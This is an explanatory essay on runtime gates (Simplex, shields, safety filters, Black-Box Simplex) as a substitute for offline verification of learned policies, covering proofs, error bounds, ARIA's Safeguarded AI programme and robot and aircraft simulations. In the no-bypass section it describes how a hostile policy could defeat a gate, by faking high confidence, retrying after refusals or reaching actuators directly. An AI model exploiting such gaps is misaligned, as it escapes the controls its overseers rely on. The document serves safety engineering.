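# Can a runtime gate on actions replace offline verification of a learned policy?

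## Learned policies, offline verification and runtime gates

A learned policy is a program that chooses actions based on training rather than hand-written rules. The term covers a neural network that steers a car, a planner that searches for good routes, and a language model that operates other software. Training tends to make a policy perform well on average, but it guarantees nothing about the next action. Engineers who need a guarantee can use offline verification, which means proving before deployment that the policy behaves safely. Or they can leave the policy unproved and add a runtime gate, a small trusted program that allows, changes or blocks each action before it takes effect.

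Gates appeal to engineers because learned policies are hard to analyse and change often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the hope that if the safety case attaches to the gate, developers can retrain or swap the policy without arguing its safety afresh. People who build gates differ on how far a gate removes the need to verify the policy. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump as a whole has to be certifiably safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recommend gates for aircraft and spacecraft but still want some confidence in the policy itself.

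### The parts

The state is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next. For a car on a straight road that is its distance from the obstacle ahead and its speed. A world model is a mathematical description of how states change under actions:

x′ = f(x, a, w)

Here x is the present state, a the action, x′ the next state, and w a disturbance, such as a gust or a bump, that the designer can bound but not control. Every proof about the system and every check a gate makes is a calculation within some world model, so the results are conditional guarantees, which hold only while the stated assumptions about the world hold.

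The specification is the formal statement of what must not happen, or may happen with at most a given probability. Most work on gates concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety property as one where every history that violates it has a finite initial part that no continuation can repair. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property, since a crash happens at a definite moment. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. No finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated, because the required event, here the car's arrival, might still happen later.

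A gate that refuses an action needs a fallback, a behaviour that takes over and is usually simple and well understood. A ground vehicle's fallback can be to brake to a halt. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a loiter circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, since it cannot stop in the air.

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. A safe set is smaller, containing only states from which some behaviour can keep the system within the rules forever. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in the constraint set, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in any safe set. The largest safe set that the machine's physical limits permit is called the viability kernel. A particular fallback may protect only part of this kernel.

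An action is viable if it causes no violation and leaves the system in a state from which the fallback can still keep it safe. A gate is sound if it admits only viable actions, and permissive if it refuses few actions that would have been safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that refuses every action is sound, provided the fallback can keep the system safe from its current state.

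### What each guarantee ranges over

Write π for the policy, so that π(x) is the action it picks in state x. Offline verification establishes this:

*For every allowed starting state, every sequence of disturbances within the bounds, and every later moment, the system that follows x′ = f(x, π(x), w) is not in violation.*

The gate's check is far narrower. Let S be a safe set that the fallback can maintain. In the present state x, with the action a on the table, the gate has to establish only this:

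*For every disturbance w within the bounds, f(x, a, w) lies in S.*

Offline verification proves a claim about one fixed policy, π, that covers all starting states and all futures. If the developers retrain the network, π changes and the proof no longer applies. A runtime gate checks one action in one state, without reference to π, and must repeat the check at each step before the control deadline.

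A runtime gate still requires an offline proof of a universal claim, namely that S contains no violations and that the fallback, started anywhere in S, keeps the system in S under any disturbance. This proof is about a braking routine rather than a neural network, and engineers no longer need to prove anything about π. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the policy changes.

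### A car and a wall

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a wall. Its policy proposes an action once a second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the textbook stopping distance for a ground rover in the same position, v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is maximum deceleration. For this car that is v²/10, or 40 m at 20 m/s. The fallback is full braking, and the safe set is every combination of speed v and distance d to the wall with d at least v²/10.

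At 70 m from the wall, the policy proposes to hold speed. One second later, 50 m will remain and the car will need 40 m to stop, so the gate allows the action. At 50 m, the policy proposes to hold speed again. This would leave 30 m, less than the 40 m needed to stop, so the gate rejects the action. The brakes come on at once, and the car stops 10 m from the wall.

The gate does not have to require full braking. If the policy had proposed braking at half strength, 2.5 m/s², at 50 m, the car would have slowed to 17.5 m/s with 31.25 m left. It needs about 30.6 m to stop from that speed under full braking, so the proposal would pass.

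Now take a cruder gate that refuses an action only if the car would hit the wall within the next second. At 50 m it admits holding speed, since 30 m will remain. That action passes the check but makes a crash unavoidable, because even full braking from 30 m ends in a collision at 10 m/s. At 30 m the gate admits holding speed again, since 10 m will remain. At 10 m it refuses, and the car brakes as hard as it can but hits the wall at about 17 m/s.

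According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a disaster. Any useful gate therefore has to account for what can happen after the next state, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. In the region-based version, engineers compute and store the safe set beforehand, and the gate checks whether the predicted next state falls inside it. For the car, this means comparing d with v²/10. The simulation-based version has no stored safe set. Instead, the gate predicts the next state and simulates the fallback from there until the system either breaks a rule or comes to rest somewhere known to be safe. For the proposal to hold speed at 50 m, the simulation starts braking at 30 m and 20 m/s. The simulated car is 12.5 m from the wall after one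 second and reaches it after two, still moving at 10 m/s, so the gate rejects the proposal.

Both versions give the same answers here. For machines with many state variables, working out the whole safe set can be intractable, while simulating one recovery still takes little computation. However, a long simulated recovery is more sensitive to noise and to mistakes in the model.

### Simplex, shields and safety filters

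Engineers have invented the gate several times under different names. The oldest line of work traced here is the Simplex architecture, which had nothing to do with machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories that were afraid to upgrade their control software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department had found a way to raise a plant's yield, but the line manager blocked it because the last code change had brought the whole process down. They proposed running new software with an old, trusted controller monitoring it. To demonstrate this, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control program while it ran. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied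 the scheme to a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

Sha turned the engineering fix into a general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its items, check in a single pass that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or a timer runs out. The output is then always correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does.

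The analogy with control is imperfect because, as Sha notes, a checker can tell whether a list is in order, but there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. A gate can still check whether the command leaves the system recoverable. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others, even if their correctness can't be checked. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should operate within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, derived from the Boeing 747, can handle.

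Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Alshiekh and colleagues wanted to protect systems during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Before training starts, they compute the shield from the specification and a coarse model of the environment by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid a violation from then on. A "preemptive" shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a "post-posed" shield replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

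Their example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once switched, must stay in its new position for three seconds. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The water level corresponds to the car's distance from the wall, and the three-second rule to the car's momentum.

Control theorists developed a runtime gate called the safety filter. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one for racing cars that checks proposed inputs in real time and changes them when necessary before they reach the vehicle. Many filters make the smallest change that keeps the system safe instead of switching to a fallback controller. A common tool is the control barrier function, a function h that is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its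 edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h nears zero.

For the car, h can be the distance to spare, d − v²/10. Braking at rate b makes h change at the rate −v + vb/5. Suppose h may shrink by at most its own value per second. At 70 m and 20 m/s, h is 30 and holding speed shrinks it by 20 per second, so the filter lets the policy hold speed. At 50 m and the same speed, h is 10. The rule then requires −20 + 4b ≥ −10, so b must be at least 2.5. The filter applies half braking where a Simplex switch would apply full braking, then continuously recalculates the required braking as the car slows.

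*Safety with Agency* (2025) lists other filters based on reachability analysis, model predictive control or Lyapunov functions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the sets of states in which each leaves the policy's command unchanged, which is one way to measure how permissive a gate is. Hobbs and colleagues call the whole field runtime assurance (RTA). The terms used in this field correspond roughly as follows.

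| Literature | Policy | Gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | advanced or high-performance controller | decision module, safety monitor | baseline or safe controller |
| Shielding | learning agent | shield | safe action chosen by the shield |
| Safety filters | nominal or desired control | safety filter | safety or backup controller |
| Runtime assurance | primary controller | RTA mechanism | backup controller |

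### Alarms and safer training

A runtime gate needs both a monitor and a way to override unsafe actions. *Physical AI* (2026) splits a safety filter into a part that evaluates each command and a part that replaces unsafe ones. An alarm has only the first part, so it helps only if somebody responds. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. As the jet dived, a recorded altitude warning and the instructor's shouts over the radio had no effect. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The policy in this case was a human pilot rather than a learned one, but the gating mechanism is the same.

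The gate must also be able to intervene on every command the policy sends to the actuators, the motors and brakes that carry commands out. Wan and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy can reach the actuators only through the gate. If the policy can bypass the gate, the gate may still warn of unsafe actions but can't be relied on to stop them.

Training a policy to be safer changes which actions it tends to propose but doesn't rule out unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the learner whenever the shield corrects it. They conclude that the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

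In an experiment by Phan and colleagues, whether a controller proposed unrecoverable actions depended on how it was trained. They trained neural controllers to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms, and tested each controller from the same 1,000 random starts. When they replaced every unrecoverable action during training with the fallback's action and let the controller learn from the replacement, the resulting controllers proposed unrecoverable actions in every test run. When they instead penalised unrecoverable proposals during training, the resulting controllers made none in the tests.

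The penalty clearly produced better policies, but a clean record over 1,000 random starts is a weaker guarantee than it looks. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, it is compatible with a failure in roughly one start in 330. The controllers from the replacement arm are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to switch a gate off after training. Because the fallback's actions had replaced their mistakes, they had learned to balance the pendulum only with the gate in place.

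## The argument that a checked gate makes an unchecked policy safe

The argument that a gate can stand in for a proof about the policy has six premises.

1. Every action passes through the gate before it takes effect.
2. The world model covers everything that can happen, so the real next state is always f(x, a, w) for some disturbance w within the bounds.
3. The gate's information about the present state is accurate enough for its check to give the right answer.
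4. The fallback can keep the system safe from the starting state and from every state that an admitted action can lead to.
5. The requirement is a safety property.
6. The gate and the fallback are easier to verify than the policy.

Conclusion: the policy itself needs no proof.

Premises 1 to 5 are meant to make the system safe. Premise 6 is about how much work verification takes. If the fallback were as hard to verify as the neural network, engineers might as well verify the network.

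### The induction

Induction over time steps proves that premises 1 to 5 are enough. Let S be the safe set that the fallback maintains, and let β(x) be the action the fallback takes in state x. Engineers have proved offline that no state in S is a violation, and that f(x, β(x), w) is in S whenever x is in S and w is within the bounds.

*Start.* The system begins in S, so it is not in violation.

For the inductive step, suppose the present state x is in S and the policy proposes an action a. If the gate admits a, it has checked that f(x, a, w) is in S for every w within the bounds. If the gate refuses a, the fallback applies β(x) instead, and the offline proof shows that f(x, β(x), w) is in S for every such w. No other action can reach the actuators, so the next state is in S either way.

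By induction the system stays in S at every later moment, and no state in S is a violation.

This proof makes no assumptions about the policy π. It uses the proposal a only after a has passed the check, so the induction holds for every policy, whether a comes from a trained network, a random choice or an attacker trying to crash the car.

Suppose the car from the earlier example, 70 m from the wall at 20 m/s, has a terrible policy that always proposes full throttle, which adds 5 m/s every second. After one second at full throttle, the car would be doing 25 m/s with 47.5 m left and would need 62.5 m to stop, so the gate blocks the first proposal and the car brakes to 15 m/s. The gate also blocks the second proposal, and the car slows to 10 m/s with 40 m left. The gate allows the third proposal because the car would reach 15 m/s with 27.5 m left and would need 22.5 m to stop. The ride is awful,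 but the car never enters a state from which full braking would fail to stop it before the wall.

If a premise is false, a specific step of the proof fails. Without premise 1, a refused command might still reach the motors. Without premise 2, the real next state may lie outside the set the gate checked. On ice that halves the braking force, for example, the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, but a gate still set for 40 m would let it hold speed at 70 m from the wall. Premise 3 fails if, for example, a sensor reads 60 m when the true distance is 50 m. The gate then lets the car hold speed because it calculates that 40 m will remain, and the car ends up 30 m from the wall, too close to stop. The proof needs premise 4 for the start of the induction and for the case where the gate refuses a command.

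Premise 5 allows the last step, from "no state is a violation" to "the run is safe". The requirement can still involve history, as long as the state records it. For the water tank whose valve must hold its position for three seconds, the state needs a timer as well as a water level. Adding a record to the state doesn't work for "the car eventually arrives", because a car that parks 70 m from the wall and never moves again stays in S forever without arriving.

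### A bound for gates that make mistakes

The induction assumes that the gate's check is never wrong. Many gates have to estimate the state from noisy sensors, so they will sometimes admit an action they should have refused. Wan and colleagues prove a version of the result for such gates.

In their setup, the gate draws up a set of acceptable actions at each step. If the policy's choice is in the set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The gate fails at step t if its set contains even one action that is not viable, whether or not the policy picks it. Let ᾱₜ be an upper limit on the probability of that failure, given any history the gate might have observed. Let η be an upper limit on the probability that the design-time certificate fails. This certificate is the offline argument that no violation occurs as long as every admitted action is viable and the fallback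 only takes over after a run of sound decisions. Their Theorem 1(b) states that, over a run of T steps,

P(violation at any step up to T) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

The limit applies to every policy, and it stays the same if somebody swaps the policy in the middle of a run.

If the certificate holds and the gate never fails, the induction shows that no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires the certificate to fail or the gate to fail at some step, so by the union bound its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those failures. The policy affects how likely each history is, but the proof doesn't require those probabilities because ᾱₜ holds for every history.

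Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the gate's failure probability is at most one in a million at each step, and the certificate's is at most one in ten thousand. The chance of a violation is then at most 0.0011, regardless of who wrote the policy. This bound grows with the length of the run. If the gate observes the state exactly and its check is deterministic, every ᾱₜ is zero and the bound reduces to η, which Wan and colleagues identify as the classical Simplex guarantee.

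The theorem covers every policy, including those that can observe the true state when the gate can't, that can observe all the noise so far and the gate's set, and that coordinate their choices over time. These abilities don't help a hostile policy at a step where the gate's set contains only viable actions, because it can't choose a harmful action from that set.

The theorem needs three assumptions. One is a measurability condition, which holds automatically when there are finitely many possible actions. The other two are much harder to satisfy.

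The no-bypass assumption is premise 1 plus a requirement that the gate's set not depend on unverified information from the policy. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence, which a policy can bypass by always reporting maximum confidence. The gate can safely narrow an already certified set to the actions the policy suggested, since this can only remove options. The gate's guarantee must also cover the whole set at once, because if the gate only tests proposals one at a time to a fixed error rate, a policy that retries after each refusal can eventually get a bad action through.

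The design-time certificate assumption covers most of premises 2 and 4, but η also has to hold for every policy, which is a strict requirement. Suppose the certificate for a self-driving car relies on other drivers keeping their distance, which they nearly always do around a careful car. For the theorem to apply, they would have to keep their distance just as reliably around a car whose policy cuts in front of them.

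The theorem gives a sufficient condition for safety but, as Wan and colleagues state, not a necessary one. An action that fails the viability test lacks a certificate but may do no harm, so the true rate of violations can be far below the limit. Wan and colleagues also leave open how engineers should determine which actions are viable or obtain the certificate. Engineers can use the theorem to add up the risks once they have a limit on each, but whether those limits are small for a real machine depends on premises 2, 3 and 4, not on the theorem.

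### Retraining without a new safety case

Engineers turn to gates hoping to change the policy without reopening the safety case, and the theorem supports that hope. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and in regulated industries somebody has to approve it. Wan and colleagues note that learned components change too often for engineers to recertify the whole system each time, but that with a gate "the generator sits outside the safety case" ("generator" is their word for the policy).

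Without a gate, a team that retrains its policy every week would need a new proof each time, and any of these proofs may fail or take longer than a week. A gate also lets a team use a policy whose inner workings it can't inspect, such as a language-model planner that another company hosts and updates. Offline verification rarely allows this.

The exemption covers only the policy. It holds as long as the state estimator, the gate's check and the fallback stay unchanged and the machine still matches the world model. Engineers can change the network's weights without reopening the car's safety case, but they must reopen it if worse tyres weaken the braking. If the car's maximum deceleration falls from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 m to 50 m and the old safe set is wrong.

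Keeping the policy separate from the gate can also be difficult. Many learned systems use one network both to interpret camera images and to choose actions. If the gate takes its distance reading from that network, retraining the policy changes the gate's estimate of the state, so premise 3 must be justified again. The benefit of separation is largest when the gate has its own sensors and software.

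### How far the proponents go

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, to build a "gatekeeper" for advanced AI systems. The gatekeeper would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits in applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Its primary requirement is to prove that the AI system satisfies its specification, although its name suggests a runtime gate. Most of the plan is offline work. AI models would help experts write a world model, search for proofs that a simple program can check, and train networks so that they are easy to verify.

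Runtime checking is one of the plan's options for training policies. Engineers could certify a decision-making system that includes a verifier fast enough to run in real time, instead of certifying a single network for all situations. Dalrymple sees a particular advantage where checking every possible case in advance "would require exponential computation", meaning the work multiplies with each added component until no computer can finish it. This is the strongest form of premise 6, since the gate only has to check the cases that come up.

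The plan in the same passage also includes a backup policy to switch to when verification of the high-performance policy fails. The backup should have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations, in exchange for somewhat lower performance. The backup therefore needs to meet the most demanding guarantee in the plan, as premise 4 suggests. Dalrymple recommends runtime monitoring even for networks fully verified offline, because it can detect that the real world has departed from the world model.

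*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the wider research agenda. A policy is a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The verifier therefore takes a whole policy as input, rather than a single proposed action.

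Elsewhere, the paper is less strict. It accepts a guarantee that covers either the AI system or its output, requires the verifier to approve any output before it affects the world, and, in a footnote, counts both static and runtime verification as part of the approach.

The two positions are compatible if "the policy" means the whole gated system. This system is a combined policy g that takes the action π(x) when the gate's check succeeds and β(x) when it doesn't. g is a policy under the formal definition, and the induction is an offline proof that g meets the specification for any π. On this view, adding a gate is a way to make a system easy to verify offline, and the dispute over runtime versus offline checking is partly about which component the proof has to examine.

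Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an option between approving single actions and verifying a policy for all time. Engineers could verify a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again to continue. Shorter periods make the proof easier. But a system that fails verification must shut down or move to a safe mode, so this scheme also depends on a working fallback. They note that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe.

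ARIA has since stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models were improving faster than expected and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably emerge without it. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, confirms in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million meant for this work went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach less likely than before.

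The programme is backed by £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids, but that existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, applications for the cybersecurity work are accepted on a rolling basis.

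None of ARIA's reasons is a technical finding against gates, but one resembles a failure of premise 1 on a larger scale. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, on the hypothesis that risky dual-use models might not become openly available. It now regards that hypothesis as false, and a gatekeeper has no effect on a model that someone runs without one.

With this change, ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that would have tested the idea most directly. The 2024 plan was to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, with proven limits on its risk and better performance than uncertified rivals. Ammann keeps the design in the new thesis, which describes possible systems made of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. There too, the certificate would cover their combined behaviour.

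### Three meanings of "replace"

Whether a gate can replace offline verification depends on what "replace" means, and people who disagree about gates are sometimes answering different questions.

If replacing offline verification means replacing the proof about the policy, the argument succeeds. Premises 1 to 5 imply that the system is safe whatever the policy does, so a proof about the policy would add nothing. Such a proof can still be worth having in case a premise is false, for instance if a command bypasses the gate.

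Even with a gate, the argument requires some proof before deployment. The induction starts from the offline proofs about S and the fallback, and somebody also has to verify that the gate's program computes its check correctly and finishes before the control deadline. In Wan and colleagues' theorem, η covers most of these requirements. A team that skipped this work could not give η a value, so the theorem's limit on violations would be of no use to it.

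Gates that simulate the fallback at each step do part of this work at runtime, but engineers must still prove that the simulation never makes a recovery look safer than it is, and that the system can safely stay in the state where the simulated recovery ends. The second proof is nearly trivial for a car that has stopped, but an aircraft in a loiter circle is safe only until it runs out of fuel.

A gate also cannot replace evidence that the policy does its job. Wan and colleagues' limit on violations holds even for a useless policy, such as the full-throttle one, and they state that the policy determines how often the system completes its task and how often the fallback takes over. Developers who swap in a new policy can keep the old safety case, but they still have to find out whether the new policy does its job.

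Testing is usually enough to provide that evidence, and a proof isn't needed, because the consequences of being wrong are milder. If a policy performs worse than its tests suggested, the gate blocks more of its actions and the task takes longer or fails, but the limit on violations doesn't change.

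## The fallback the gate relies on

Premise 4 is that a working fallback is always available. To ensure this, the gate needs a way to identify the states the fallback can recover from, called its safe set. For the car and the wall, a formula for stopping distance is enough. Most machines have no such formula, and finding the safe set brings back much of the difficulty that engineers avoid by not verifying the policy.

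### Finding the states a fallback can recover from

The task is easy for a linear system, in which the next state is a sum of fixed multiples of the present state variables and the action. If the limits on the state are linear too, engineers can derive a fallback and its safe set together by solving a linear matrix inequality, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software handles well. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that no comparable direct method exists when the dynamics or the limits are nonlinear. They blame this for the limited use of the Simplex architecture. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which computers control physical processes.)

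One general method for nonlinear systems lays a grid over all possible states and works out which grid points lead to a violation. At 100 points per variable, a grid covering the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A grid for a model of an F-16 fighter with 16 variables has 10³², far more than any computer can store.

Other methods look for a simple shape that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. Many use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest and keeps falling under the fallback. A system that starts inside one of the function's contours therefore stays inside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives a safe ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square, but solving the equations of motion exactly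 shows that the same controller can recover from about 94 per cent of the square. A gate that relied on the ellipse would keep the policy out of more than a quarter of the recoverable states. This system has only two variables, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complex systems the computed set may be far smaller than the true one.

A gate that simulates recoveries needs only a small set of safe states where they can end, such as standing still short of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues call this a backup set. Small safe sets are usually much easier to find than large ones, so engineers can prove one safe offline and use the simulations at runtime to determine which other states can reach it.

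### Two schools

Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to the fallback. In one, engineers put heavy effort into verifying the fallback, the monitor and the switch, so that regulators can certify a system whose policy they could never certify by itself. These engineers favour a few fixed manoeuvres that they can check in advance. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for unmanned aircraft based on the Simplex architecture.

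The other school assumes nothing about the fallback. The gate tests each recovery that the fallback proposes and keeps the last one that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. If this works, engineers can leave both the policy and the fallback unproved, and premise 4 becomes much easier to satisfy.

### How Black-Box Simplex works

Mehmood and colleagues developed the second approach into a design they call Black-Box Simplex. The gate always holds a stored command sequence, which is a finite list of actions whose last entry the system repeats forever. A sequence is permanently safe from a given state if following it from there never breaks a rule, whatever disturbances occur within the bounds. Each time step has four stages:

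1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence that starts with this action and continues with a recovery.
3. The gate checks whether the whole sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the gate stores it in place of the old one. If not, the gate keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first action in the stored sequence, and the gate deletes that action from the list unless it is the only one left.

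Suppose the car is again 70 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the stored sequence is to brake fully until the car stops and then keep the brakes on. The policy proposes to hold speed, so the fallback controller offers "hold speed for one second, then brake fully". In simulation, the car stops 10 m from the wall, so the gate accepts the sequence. The car holds speed for a second, and "brake fully" stays stored. At 50 m, the policy proposes to hold speed again. Every sequence that starts with another second at this speed ends in a crash, so the gate rejects whatever the fallback controller offers, and the car follows the stored sequence and brakes fully.

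Under the safety theorem, the system stays within the rules whatever the policy and the fallback controller produce, as long as the gate holds a permanently safe sequence at the start and accepts only permanently safe sequences.

The proof is by induction. The stored sequence is permanently safe at the start. Suppose it is permanently safe at a given step. The gate either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. The system then carries out the first action, and the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state because following it continues a run the gate has already approved. The stored sequence is therefore permanently safe at every step, so the system never breaks a rule.

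The same argument covers a check that takes too long. Engineers set a time limit, and if the gate hasn't finished by then, it abandons the check and the system takes the next action from the stored sequence. This needs no new calculation because the gate has already approved that sequence. If the policy or fallback controller gets stuck in an endless loop, the effect is the same as a refusal. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running both on hardware separate from the gate's, so that a crash in either can't stop the gate. Control returns to the policy as soon as a new sequence passes the check within the time limit.

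The fallback controller still has to be good, because a poor one reduces the system's performance, though not its safety. A second theorem gives conditions under which the gate never interferes: every action the policy proposes is recoverable, the fallback controller finds a recovery whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every permanently safe sequence. When a poor fallback controller fails to find a recovery that exists, the gate blocks an action that would have been safe.

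### Tests with robots and aircraft

In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations of the design, twelve robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side, so their direct routes all crossed at the centre. The policy and the fallback controller both planned by numerical optimisation, which can return a bad plan if it stops too early. The gate rejected ten proposals and used the stored sequence instead. All twelve robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

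In a run with seven robots, the researchers deliberately kept the robots on the stored sequence after the fallback controller had proposed crossing paths. The stored sequence kept the robots apart without further help.

The aircraft test used a detailed F-16 model and a policy that sent every aircraft straight across a circle towards the others. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress a lookup table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of the system has covered encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues adapted it to larger groups by having each aircraft run it against every other. They compared the networks acting alone and inside Black-Box Simplex, where the gate required a separation of 1,500 ft.

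| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500 ft limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours, while the gated system let them fly much closer to the policy's straight lines. The fifteen-aircraft run has 240 state variables, far too many for any grid. The aircraft in that run ended up circling one another as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

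In a test with seven aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 ft of each other. The gated system avoided collisions when the required distance was set to 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft. Engineers could easily change this distance by altering the limit in the gate, whereas changing it in the networks would have required recomputing the original tables and retraining the networks.

These results show that a controller that fails on its own can still work as a fallback. They are weaker evidence about real flight, because the starting positions were all symmetrical and the aircraft behaved exactly as the gate's model predicted. Speed could also be a problem. The system made a decision every two seconds, and a laptop ran the simulation about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds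 of flight before each deadline. Without faster code or several processors, an aircraft's gate would often have to use the stored sequence.

### What the black-box check still assumes

The theorem requires a sequence of actions that is permanently safe to be available before the first step. The robots started at rest and could remain at rest, and the aircraft could begin by flying in separate clockwise circles. If engineers switch the gate on when the system is already in danger, there may be no safe sequence to store, in which case the theorem provides no guarantee.

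The gate's model must also be accurate. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too demanding, since offline control theory makes the same assumption. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers offline verification, but the aircraft test relied on an especially favourable version of the assumption, in which the gate simulated each sequence once, with no gusts or sensor errors. The theorem covers disturbances only if the gate checks every outcome they could cause.

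The closest approach in the fifteen-aircraft run was half a foot above the required 1,500 ft, a margin one of these aircraft covers in less than a thousandth of a second. The requirement is three times the near-collision distance, so a designer could set aside part of that distance for disturbances, but nobody in the test worked out how much would be enough.

Mehmood and colleagues tried a check on the seven robots that allows for uncertainty. They calculated the full range of positions the robots could reach when small disturbances affected each step, which took about 2 milliseconds. But the robots' dynamics are linear, and the researchers call the same calculation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, such as the fifteen aircraft.

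Finally, the sequence has to end in a state that stays safe forever. For the robots, the gate checked that every pair kept its distance throughout the sequence and finished on straight paths that would never cross. The non-crossing condition is too weak. Suppose two robots are moving in the same direction along parallel lines half a unit apart, with the faster one three units behind. Their paths never cross, but the faster robot will pass within half a unit of the slower one, well under the required 1.7 units.

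The aircraft check was stricter, requiring the distance between every pair to have been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, they keep moving apart. The argument assumes that they can fly on indefinitely, and the test placed them at 1,000 ft with no hills or fuel limits.

Even a plan that passes the stricter check can become unsafe under disturbances. In the robots' uncertainty test, a disturbance could change each component of a robot's velocity by up to 0.02 units per second at every 0.3-second step. In the worst case, two robots drifting apart at 1 unit per second could stop separating after 25 steps and then drift back together. The uncertainty calculation covered only about a dozen steps, too few to reach that point. A list of commands that ends with the robots coasting is therefore not permanently safe under these disturbances, because nothing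 in the list corrects the drift.

Mehmood and colleagues suggest a better ending for such cases. The sequence can bring the system close to an equilibrium, where a simple feedback controller takes over and keeps it there. Engineers would have to prove offline that this controller works and over what region. That region is again the backup set, and the proof is much less work than verifying a fallback for the whole operating range.

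### When the system cannot stop

Stopping is a good way to end a recovery because a stationary machine usually needs no further control. A machine that can't stop needs a path it can repeat safely, such as an aircraft's loiter circle. A spacecraft near another one can follow an ellipse around it without using its engines. Hobbs and colleagues caution that such a set of orbits may have no width, so any disturbance pushes the spacecraft off it. The spacecraft then needs a controller to bring it back, and the state must include its remaining fuel.

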